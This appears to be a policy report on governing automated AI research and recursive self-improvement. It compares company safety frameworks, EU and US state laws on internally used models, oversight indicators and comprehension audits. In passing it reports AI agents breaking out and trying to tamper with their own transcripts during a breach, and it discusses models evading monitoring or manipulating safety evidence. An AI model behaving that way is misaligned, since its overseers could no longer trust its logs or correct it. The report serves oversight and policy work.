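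The two statements are compatible because the September finding was about a doubling that had already lasted for some time, whereas the November warning was partly about future models. Under the acceleration test, a sufficiently confident forecast of a doubling would be enough for Anthropic to cross the threshold.

The unreleased models that raised METR's measurement also provided new evidence. Some of the change may come from the type of document. A system card reports what a company has found, while a prospectus has to warn investors about what might happen, and leaving out a serious risk can lead to lawsuits. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

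"May imminently meet" also means that Anthropic had not yet declared the threshold crossed. Ajeya Cotra thought the company seemed to have crossed it already, which shows that informed people can apply the same definition differently.

### What Anthropic would then have to do

Crossing the threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. The firmest new duty concerns outside review of its Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes regularly to describe its models' dangers and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. The policy calls a model that crosses the threshold "highly capable". If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version.

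Anthropic would ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions. The reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on working with companies like Anthropic. It may publish criticism but not confidential information. These terms are looser than those METR accepted for its November study.

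Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses risks from automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly. This includes models that customers cannot use. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when it starts using the model.

The policy also lists safeguards that Anthropic plans for this stage:

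- It will keep logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models.
- It will run ambitious research projects on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- It will test its models' behaviour systematically, in part by examining what happens inside them.
- Its own testers should become better at getting past its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme (which pays people for finding such weaknesses).

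Anthropic sets out detailed goals for work like this in a separate roadmap and describes them as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It reported in April that the security projects had begun.

The strictest standards in Anthropic's policy are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to meeting them on its own. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even its own chief executive couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models haven't acquired dangerous goals. By then, AI may have done much of the safety analysis, so the developer should also consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

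### The dropped promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the general commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which the 2024 version had maintained. Under the May 2025 version, the company had to have the required safeguards in place before deploying a model that had passed a capability threshold, or else act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime.

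Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

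Under the policy, Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level of capability has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own measures are at least as good.

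This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or secretive. A company would lose the most by pausing in that case, which is probably also the one most people had in mind when they worried about a race. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and since April its policy has stated explicitly that the company remains free to do so, though any company is free to pause with or without a policy.

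*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, argues that the promise to pause was the only part of Anthropic's 2023 policy that bound the company, and that Anthropic gave it up before raising money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's and filing to go public. The timing doesn't prove a commercial motive, but it does show why such a promise is valuable, since a company most needs to be bound when it is under commercial pressure.

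Anthropic's argument is stronger against a long pause by one company than against a short one, because a short pause might fix a specific problem without giving up the company's place at the frontier. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", and remained a leading developer.

Conditional promises can also fail to prevent a race between two companies that would both prefer a joint delay. If each will stop only when it has strong evidence that the other is safe, and neither publishes enough to convince the other, both keep going. Fortune (2025) reported that, under its framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

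Anthropic's two promises to delay depend on information about competitors that it will often lack unless outside assessors or a regulator supply it. Anthropic also thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### Signals that arrive late

OpenAI's speed-up test can detect acceleration only after it has started. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 15 months' worth of 2024 progress before the company could say that the speed-up had lasted. The alternative sign, a superhuman research scientist, might appear earlier, but OpenAI would need a way to recognise it. AI already surpasses people at some narrow research tasks, and according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the framework, OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing such narrow ability from a superhuman research scientist.

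Anthropic partly avoids the delay by counting a doubling that it expects, but that doubling is hard to forecast. METR's estimate has such a wide margin of error that a company could reasonably either wait for more evidence or act at once.

The baseline matters as much as the current speed. Anthropic compares its progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Epoch AI's finding that the industry's best scores grew 90% faster after April 2024 shows how much the choice of period can affect the comparison. If Anthropic's pace had changed in the same way, doubling the earlier rate would require progress only about 5% faster than the later rate, while doubling the later rate would require progress 3.8 times as fast as the earlier rate.

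Choosing the fastest period makes false alarms less likely. But as AI takes over more of the work, fewer recent months are free of its influence. The last part of METR's baseline, after Anthropic launched its coding agent, may already include some help from AI. If so, the baseline pace looks too fast and the acceleration too small. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2024 doesn't have this problem, but it gets less informative every year because the company's staff and computing power have also changed since then.

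Around the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of measure in *People must remain in control of the future*. It suggested that developers share a series of capability thresholds based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model might give it one in six, for a perplexity of 6. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, OpenAI thinks the main question should be whether people can still monitor the model.

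A developer can measure perplexity during training, before the model has done any research, and doesn't need to know what caused an improvement. That would solve both the delay and the problem of attributing progress to AI. However, perplexity depends on which text the developer tests on, and it doesn't show what a model can do with tools or after further training. Software self-improvement can work through those routes, so a company could greatly speed up its research while its models' perplexity hardly changed. OpenAI recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations for now.

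Some safeguards don't depend on a threshold. On 18 November OpenAI published measures for the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages of a model's life. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains its frontier models offline and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop research computing.

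These measures apply before anyone has decided whether the model is dangerous, which helps when signs of danger appear late, but they also use resources continuously. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing power for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The 14-day waiting period proposed in November is similar because it begins when training ends and doesn't require anyone to measure acceleration.

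### Companies that judge themselves

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the Risk Report and any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its competitors' AI is dangerous too.

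The trust has more power than this suggests, because it can elect and remove a majority of the board. But Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also describes "closing the loop", his phrase for recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without it. So the people who decide whether the threshold has been crossed are also responsible for a business that depends on getting closer to it.

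This doesn't necessarily lead them to understate progress, since faster research may also attract investors. The same October prospectus also contains a warning that could put investors off. As quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, it says that using AI to accelerate research may cause capabilities to advance faster than the company's safety work. Outsiders can't tell an honest judgement from a convenient one, whether the company reports fast or slow progress.

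OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest and has used fewer outside checks on self-improvement than on other dangers. The critique of its "red line" notes that outside organisations, including the US government's AI testing centre, tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity for OpenAI. Self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator. The critique recommends that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They would need access to internal research data, because testing the model alone can't show how much it speeds up the company's work.

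The dispute after the Hugging Face break-in shows that a threshold's wording can allow more than one reading. OpenAI, which had the final say on how to apply its threshold, was treating its newest model as High for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if breaking out and attacking another company didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how its threshold worked. But Fortune also reported that the threshold might require a more severe kind of attack, such as one that gains control of a computer's operating system.

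The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI was by then rewriting its framework. The 2025 version had not specified which safeguards would be adequate at that level for either cybersecurity or self-improvement. A company that sets this standard after its own model exists will find it hard to choose one the model can't meet.

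Anthropic must show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously, and about once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. These checks make it harder to hide a breach of the rules, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to declare that the threshold has been crossed.

### Telling routine development from true RSI

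The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, is trying to set thresholds for recursive self-improvement (RSI) that don't depend on any one company's definition. The institute says there is broad agreement that RSI is a significant security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It plans to work out the thresholds with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies, along with procedures for responding as a system approaches them.

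The institute defines RSI by two steps. An AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then makes further improvements. Routine AI development often includes only the first step. If a model finds a way to make training 5% cheaper, and engineers use the saving to produce the next model on the usual schedule, AI has improved AI, but the better model hasn't yet improved anything. If the next model finds a larger saving because it is more capable, and the one after that finds a still larger one, the improvements have started to compound.

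By the institute's definition, a company could have RSI while people still approved every step. OpenAI bases its commitments on the narrower idea of full autonomy. In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, it wrote that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. A company could follow that rule and still have a self-improvement loop that meets the institute's definition.

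In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in the initiative's series, Krystal Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement (RSI) and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This focus on configurations improves on thresholds based only on the model. The institute expects RSI to emerge gradually from models, their tools and the software that coordinates them, rather than from a single breakthrough.

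Two companies could use the same model in different ways. At one, the model proposes changes to a training program, and an engineer tests each change before using it. At the other, thousands of copies of the model choose the experiments, edit the training data and start new runs, while staff read a weekly summary. A test of the model would give the same result at both companies, but the second needs stronger safeguards. An inspector could see the difference from permissions, logs and approval records, without estimating a rate of progress.

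Such a rule would also be easier to apply early, because a company has to give its AI these permissions before the AI can use them. But it could miss a company that keeps a person at every approval point but gives that person no time to think. An inspector would have to check how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they reject the AI's proposals.

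## Laws enacted in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly identical provisions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers a much wider range of products and adds duties for developers of the most capable models. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, SB 315.

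The European, Californian and New York laws do not limit how much research a company may hand over to AI. They require companies to assess risks and report them, mostly to officials. How well the laws address self-improvement depends a lot on whether those duties begin when a company uses a model internally or only when customers can use it.

### Products that keep learning after sale

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) deals most directly with the mildest form of self-improvement, in which a product keeps learning after its release. These provisions apply to high-risk systems, such as software that companies use to choose between job applicants.

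Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a hiring tool that learns from recruiters' decisions to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. Such a loop could form if the tool ranked graduates of certain universities highly, recruiters interviewed more of them as a result, and the tool learned from those interviews to keep ranking them highly.

Article 43 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that change after passing inspection. A system must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after any substantial modification. Changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. For example, the maker of a hiring tool could declare in advance that the tool will adjust the weight of each qualification every month. If the tool later began to judge applicants by their voices, the maker would need a new assessment.

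This rule is sensible when the maker can describe in advance what the system will learn. It would be much harder to apply to an AI research agent, which is useful largely because it finds things nobody could have listed beforehand. Companies don't have to comply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

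### Models that train other models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Recital 110 lists models that train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they don't impose duties. Article 55 does, and it requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

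The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of their working groups. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

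The code treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and requires signatories to consider loss of control. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, lists self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" among the possible causes of loss of control.

Some of the code's reporting duties come close to covering the feedback loop itself. Before selling a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

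Each signatory must also reassess its safety framework at least once a year after a model goes on sale, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One such reason under the code is a material change in how the company develops its models, if the company can reasonably foresee that the change will make a model's risks unacceptable. A move from AI that assists researchers to AI that leads most of the research could qualify.

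The code requires a company to estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions. This is more demanding than Anthropic's warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. A signatory that had defined risk tiers for automated research would have to add dates to such a statement and justify them. The AI Office would receive the unredacted framework.

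Under the code, a signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. But each company defines its own risk tiers and decides what counts as acceptable, so how strict the rule is depends on the company's own framework.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model that nobody can buy

The AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it applies to a model that only the developer's own staff can use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out several arguments that it does. The most persuasive one for a research model has five steps:

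1. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU. Its definition of this phrase includes supplying a system "for own use".
2. A model can't do research by itself. The company has to connect it to code, tools and computing power, which makes it part of an AI system.
3. When the company makes that system available to its staff in the EU, it puts the system into service.
4. The special duties for general-purpose models begin only when a company places a model on the market. But under recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as being on the market.
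5. The duties therefore apply, even though no customer can buy the model.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) accept the same route and expect it to cover most general-purpose models that companies use internally. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to weaker, specialised systems inside a company but not to its most capable models, which pose the greater risk.

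The argument is weakest at the fourth step, because it relies on a recital. European courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override the law's articles. Recital 97 also makes an exception to the duties for a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, if these aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim this exception for its research agents, but if they are building the next model it will sell, their work looks fairly essential to a product.

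A company might also rely on the Act's exemption for systems developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act contrasts this with product-oriented research but doesn't define either. Pistillo looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. There, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes improving a production process. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not an agent that looks for ways to train commercial models more efficiently.

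The analogy has limits. Scale is a poor test of whether a project is purely scientific, because some purely scientific projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are enormous. Purpose can also be hard to judge, because a general discovery about how models learn may become the basis of next year's product. Still, a company would struggle to show that a system that builds its commercial models has a purely scientific purpose.

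Article 2(8) also exempts research and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. A marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that this exemption is still in the Act after the July 2026 amendments. The exemption makes automated AI research hard to classify. When one model trains another, the company is using the first model and developing the second, so the same work could be both regulated use and exempt development. Pistillo argues that the exemption covers only the model that isn't yet in use. That seems right if the first model has been doing research for months, but less clear if staff are trying it out between training runs.

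The simplest way for a US company to avoid the Act may be to keep a model, and the research it produces, away from its European staff. The argument for applying the Act before release depends on use in the EU, so the company would have a much better case that the Act didn't apply until it released something in Europe.

### How California and New York treat internal use

The two state laws leave less doubt, because both mention internal use explicitly. They apply mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company has four main duties that matter for self-improvement:

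- It must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight.
- It must review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one "extensively" inside the company.
- It must send officials a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every quarter.
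- It must report critical safety incidents, and say whether they involved internal use.

The companies must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model they deploy. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so this duty doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company. Officials receive some information about internal use, but the public learns only how the company says it manages the risk.

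Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long a company uses a model, how much work the model does, or how far staff rely on the results. The ambiguity matters most in the early weeks, when a company might call its use of a new model a trial, and less once thousands of agents are running on the model, which is extensive by any measure. California's requirement for quarterly summaries doesn't depend on the word, so a company that avoided the early review would still have to summarise any assessment it had made.

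The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 probably leaves out more. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control. Faster research is not on the list. A company whose models had doubled its pace of progress could truthfully report that it saw little catastrophic risk without mentioning the doubling.

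The incident rules have similar limits. SB 53 covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts during the Hugging Face break-in, which took place in a test of hacking ability, not honesty. One could reasonably argue that such behaviour meets the definition, but a company could dispute whether it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

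### One unreleased model under each law

Suppose a Californian company with offices in New York and Dublin finishes training a model called A in January. Until June, staff in all three places use A to design experiments, write training code and generate data for its successor, B. The company never sells A.

| | What it must assess | What it must tell officials about A |
|---|---|---|
| EU, if A counts as on the market | Systemic risks, including A's ability to automate AI research and the risk of losing control | It notifies the Commission of A. If it has signed the code, the AI Office also receives its framework, a Model Report and reports of serious incidents |
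| EU, if A doesn't count | Nothing specifically for A | Nothing specifically about A |
| California | Catastrophic risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential quarterly summaries, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York | Catastrophic risk from internal use | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives the company's registration, confidential quarterly summaries, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |

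Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

EU law requires a company to report either a lot about A or almost nothing. Kwon and Casper take a middle position, in which the AI Office would see mainly the company's general framework and any serious incidents, because detailed Model Reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. But this is hard to reconcile with the route through recital 97, which they also accept. If building A into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company would presumably have to file a Model Report on A. If it doesn't count, the AI Office may not hear of A's work until the company releases B, when that work is already finished.

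The company's duties in Illinois would depend on the same questions as elsewhere, such as whether SB 315 treats internal use as deployment and whether the required reports must cover internal use. Kwon and Casper's comparison doesn't include the Illinois law.

The two state laws don't require the company to tell anyone what share of the work on B was done by A, how many copies of A were running, or how much faster the research went. The company also doesn't have to report which decisions people still made, or whether they understood the results. Officials receive summaries, not the test results behind them, and neither law gives them a way to check the company's account independently. The European code would require the company to describe A's role in developing other models, but not to give any figures.

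Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The law's protections apply to staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer whose job was to speed up training might not qualify, even if they noticed that nobody was checking A's code. According to Kwon and Casper, the RAISE Act has no equivalent protections.

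### Changes between reports

Regulators traditionally inspect a product, approve it and check it again later. Kwon and Casper argue that this approach works poorly for models that a company uses internally. A model sold to customers has to stay fairly stable because customers build their own software around it, but staff can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions.

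The laws require companies to report significant changes, but companies decide which changes are significant. Under the European code, a signatory updates its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe its earlier safety case no longer holds. The state laws require each company to explain in its framework how it decides whether it has modified a model enough to require disclosure.

Small changes can add up without any single one looking important. If a company improved an internal model by 1% on each of 60 working days, the model would be about 82% better at the end of the quarter (1.01^60 ≈ 1.82). A rule that companies must report any change above 5% would not cover any of these improvements. To prevent this, a regulator could require companies to measure each change against the last version they reported, not against the previous day's version.

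Quarterly reports can also be too slow. Pistillo cites METR's finding that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their best public ones. A company could therefore use a model for research, release it and start using the next one between two reports. California also allows a company to propose a different reasonable schedule.

A regulator also has to know that a model exists before it can ask about it. Customers, journalists and rival companies provide information about a product on the market, but not about a purely internal model. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. To show that a law applies to a company, officials may need to know how much computing power it used for training, but they may have no right to demand that figure until they have shown that the law applies.

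New York solves part of this problem by requiring large developers to register and to renew their registration every two years. California has no register. The companies that do the most automated research are already well known, so the circular problem matters more for a newcomer that trains a very large model in secret. A register of companies doesn't give officials the information they lack about the well-known companies' models and what those models are doing.

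### Penalties and enforcement up to December 2026

| | EU duties for models with systemic risk | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties began or begin | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine in the European Union would be $1.5 billion. In California it would be $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of the company's revenue. Fines for several violations would add up, and companies also care about their reputations and their relations with officials, but a $1 million fine would hardly affect a decision about whether to slow down research worth billions.

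SB 53 could be stronger than its fines suggest, because a large developer violates the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework. California's attorney general can therefore enforce a promise in Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to describe their plans as goals. Anthropic's distinction between public targets and "hard commitments" could matter in court.

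Regulators have had little time to enforce these laws. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not request information, demand access to models or order recalls under the EU rules until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. By the start of December 2026, California's law had been in force for eleven months. New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

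The meaning of the laws is also unsettled. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper described key boundaries of the AI Act as untested, and in the May 2026 version of his text, Pistillo still treats the Act's application to internal models as an open question. A company asking today whether it must report a model like A in Europe would get an answer based on commentary and comparisons with other EU laws, including the one on chemicals.

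### Standard indicators of research automation

Chan and colleagues object that reporting rules either miss internal research or name no indicators. The European code illustrates the first problem because it may not apply to a model used only internally, though it does call for information about AI's role in research. The state laws cover internal use but illustrate the second problem, since they don't require developers to report how much of the research AI is doing.

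The proposed remedy is a standard set of indicators that every frontier developer would report. Companies already publish some figures, but each chooses its own, so readers can't use them to tell which company has automated more of its research. Anthropic, for example, reports the share of research that Claude leads, while OpenAI reports how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths.

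In a separate paper from March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and a different group of co-authors suggest what to measure. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes it, the list includes how well AI performs on research tests, how quickly computing efficiency improves, and what staff think. It also includes two ways to check oversight:

- **A sabotage drill.** The company tells an AI system to undermine its research, for example by spoiling an experiment, and sees whether its normal oversight catches it.
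- **A review of past mistakes.** The company examines the defects it has found and records how serious they were, how long they went unnoticed, and how much checking by people or by AI the work had received.

Suppose a company found that serious defects went unnoticed for an average of four days when a person had read the code, and 25 days when only AI had checked it. That would be useful evidence that automated checking wasn't good enough, if the two kinds of code were similarly difficult. But the company would get this evidence late, because it can only count the defects it has found.

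Some indicators are also ambiguous. If staff intervene in fewer of an agent's tasks each month, the agent may have become more reliable, or the staff may have stopped looking closely. A sabotage drill helps distinguish between these explanations because the company knows there is something to find.

Indicators would be fairly easy to add to existing law. The Californian and New York laws already provide for confidential quarterly summaries, and they could require the same ten or so figures in each. This would deal with much of the companies' concern about trade secrets, but it would leave open what officials should do with the figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a value for any such measure that would show the risk was too high.

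### Asking staff to explain the work

The paper itself proposes testing whether people still understand the research they are responsible for. An independent auditor chooses a contribution, such as a new training method, a dataset or the conclusion of an experiment. It may come from hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted the results then explain it to the auditor without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Between them, they must understand every key aspect, though no single person has to know everything.

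The auditor expects more knowledge of some aspects than of others:

| Aspect of the work | What staff must show |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, and the process that produced it | Thorough understanding |
| Main findings and analysis of the results | Good familiarity and proper care |
| What happens inside the model, and why it behaves as it does | No more than is generally known in the industry |

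If the staff fail, they must stop developing that contribution, and the company can't release anything that depends on it until they fix the problem. They can appeal. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release work, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. This gives regulators a result that leads directly to a consequence, which the indicators don't provide.

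There is some evidence that understanding is declining. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They weren't significantly faster on average. Because the experiments studied people learning something new, they may overstate the effect on experts.

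The paper also analyses leading open-source AI projects. They are producing more code, but people write fewer review comments per line, and far fewer when the code comes from automated accounts. This is consistent with reviewers being unable to keep up. But comments are only a rough measure of attention, since clean code needs fewer of them, and open-source projects may differ from frontier developers.

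Auditors would examine only a sample of the work, which keeps the cost down but limits what they can find. If staff didn't understand 10% of a company's contributions, auditors who tested 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one of those. If staff didn't understand 1%, the chance would be 18%. Audits are therefore much better at detecting a general decline than at finding a single dangerous change. Auditors could improve the odds by concentrating on the contributions that would do the most damage if they went wrong.

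Staff could also prepare by asking an AI to explain its work and then repeating the explanation. If the explanation is correct and staff understand it, the audit has served its purpose. If the explanation is wrong, an auditor who knows less about the work than the AI may not notice. The third row of the table also leaves a serious gap. A model could have a hidden flaw from its training data, and staff could still pass the audit because nobody in the industry knows how to find such flaws.

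The AI Act already has a requirement of this type. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. But this requirement concerns people who oversee a finished product, while a comprehension audit would apply to the people who build a model. The paper recommends that AI companies adopt the audits themselves, with independent auditors embedded in the company. A legislature could make the audits a condition for using AI extensively in research.

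Companies would probably object to the delay. A failed audit stops only the affected work, so it would be much less disruptive than a general pause. But failures could become common in a company where AI produces research faster than people can follow it. The company would then have to give its staff more time to study the results, hire more people who could understand them, or let its AI do less.

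## How the US federal government is asked to prepare

The United States has no federal counterpart to the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Starting in June 2026, companies, think tanks and members of Congress proposed ways for the federal government to prepare for automated AI research, ranging from collecting better data to banning superintelligence. The most detailed plan came from the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank in Washington. On 6 August it published 23 recommendations that it considers "low-regret", meaning worth adopting even if the danger turns out to be small.

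The institute was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked for help in building the means to pace automated AI research. It found some support for the claim that companies are close to automating their research. On an open problem in AI safety, for example, Anthropic's models had achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But when the institute was writing, three months before METR's study of Anthropic, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration. The evidence about the risks was even weaker. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues admit they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

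### Pacing that starts only if a threshold is crossed

The institute's answer to this doubt is a conditional form of pacing:

1. The government and the companies work out in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each.
2. Below the thresholds, research continues as before.
3. If a company crosses a threshold, it gets incentives to move staff and computing power out of the dangerous research.
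4. Those resources go either to safety, which includes safer models and better defences for society, or to wider use of the AI that already exists. The institute's example of such use is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

Progress could remain very fast under this plan. Suppose automation has raised a company's pace to 10 times today's, and the company then moves half its AI researchers to other work. In the model Chan and colleagues use, with their average value of 1.4 for the exponent on research labour, halving the labour multiplies the pace by 0.5^1.4, or about 0.38, so the company would still progress 3.8 times as fast as today. This is only a rough illustration because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

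People who disagree about the future can also agree on the plan. Those who expect automated research to stall should think that no company will ever cross the thresholds, so they give up little by accepting them. The plan gives those who expect an intelligence explosion a response that is ready when it starts.

However, the institute doesn't propose any thresholds, leaving that to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small unit of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. It also doesn't say what the incentives would be, and crossing a threshold would lead only to "consideration" of moving resources. The institute sees planning as the main value of the guidelines. That is reasonable while nobody can say where the thresholds should be, but a company in a close race could take part in the planning and then carry on as before.

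### Five criteria and seven areas

The institute accepts a measure only if it meets five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
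- It doesn't create a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

The third criterion avoids a problem in the 2015 policy paper by Mannino and colleagues. Their expected-loss calculation depended on how much a precaution reduces the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If a measure is worthwhile even if no catastrophe occurs, it can be justified without that number.

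| Area | Chief recommendations |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies publish figures on automated research voluntarily. Congress requires them to disclose how they manage its risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| State capacity | CAISI gets at least $84 million a year, and the intelligence agencies learn more about AI development in China |
| Risk management | CAISI writes guidelines on thresholds, human oversight and how to divide resources between capabilities and safety |
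| Verification | Government and industry develop ways to check how a data centre is using its chips |
| Resilience | AI finds and repairs insecure software, DNA suppliers screen their orders, and an $80 million-a-year system detects new pathogens early |
| Lead over China | The government tightens controls on chips and chipmaking machines, protects models against theft, and makes it easier to build power lines and data centres |
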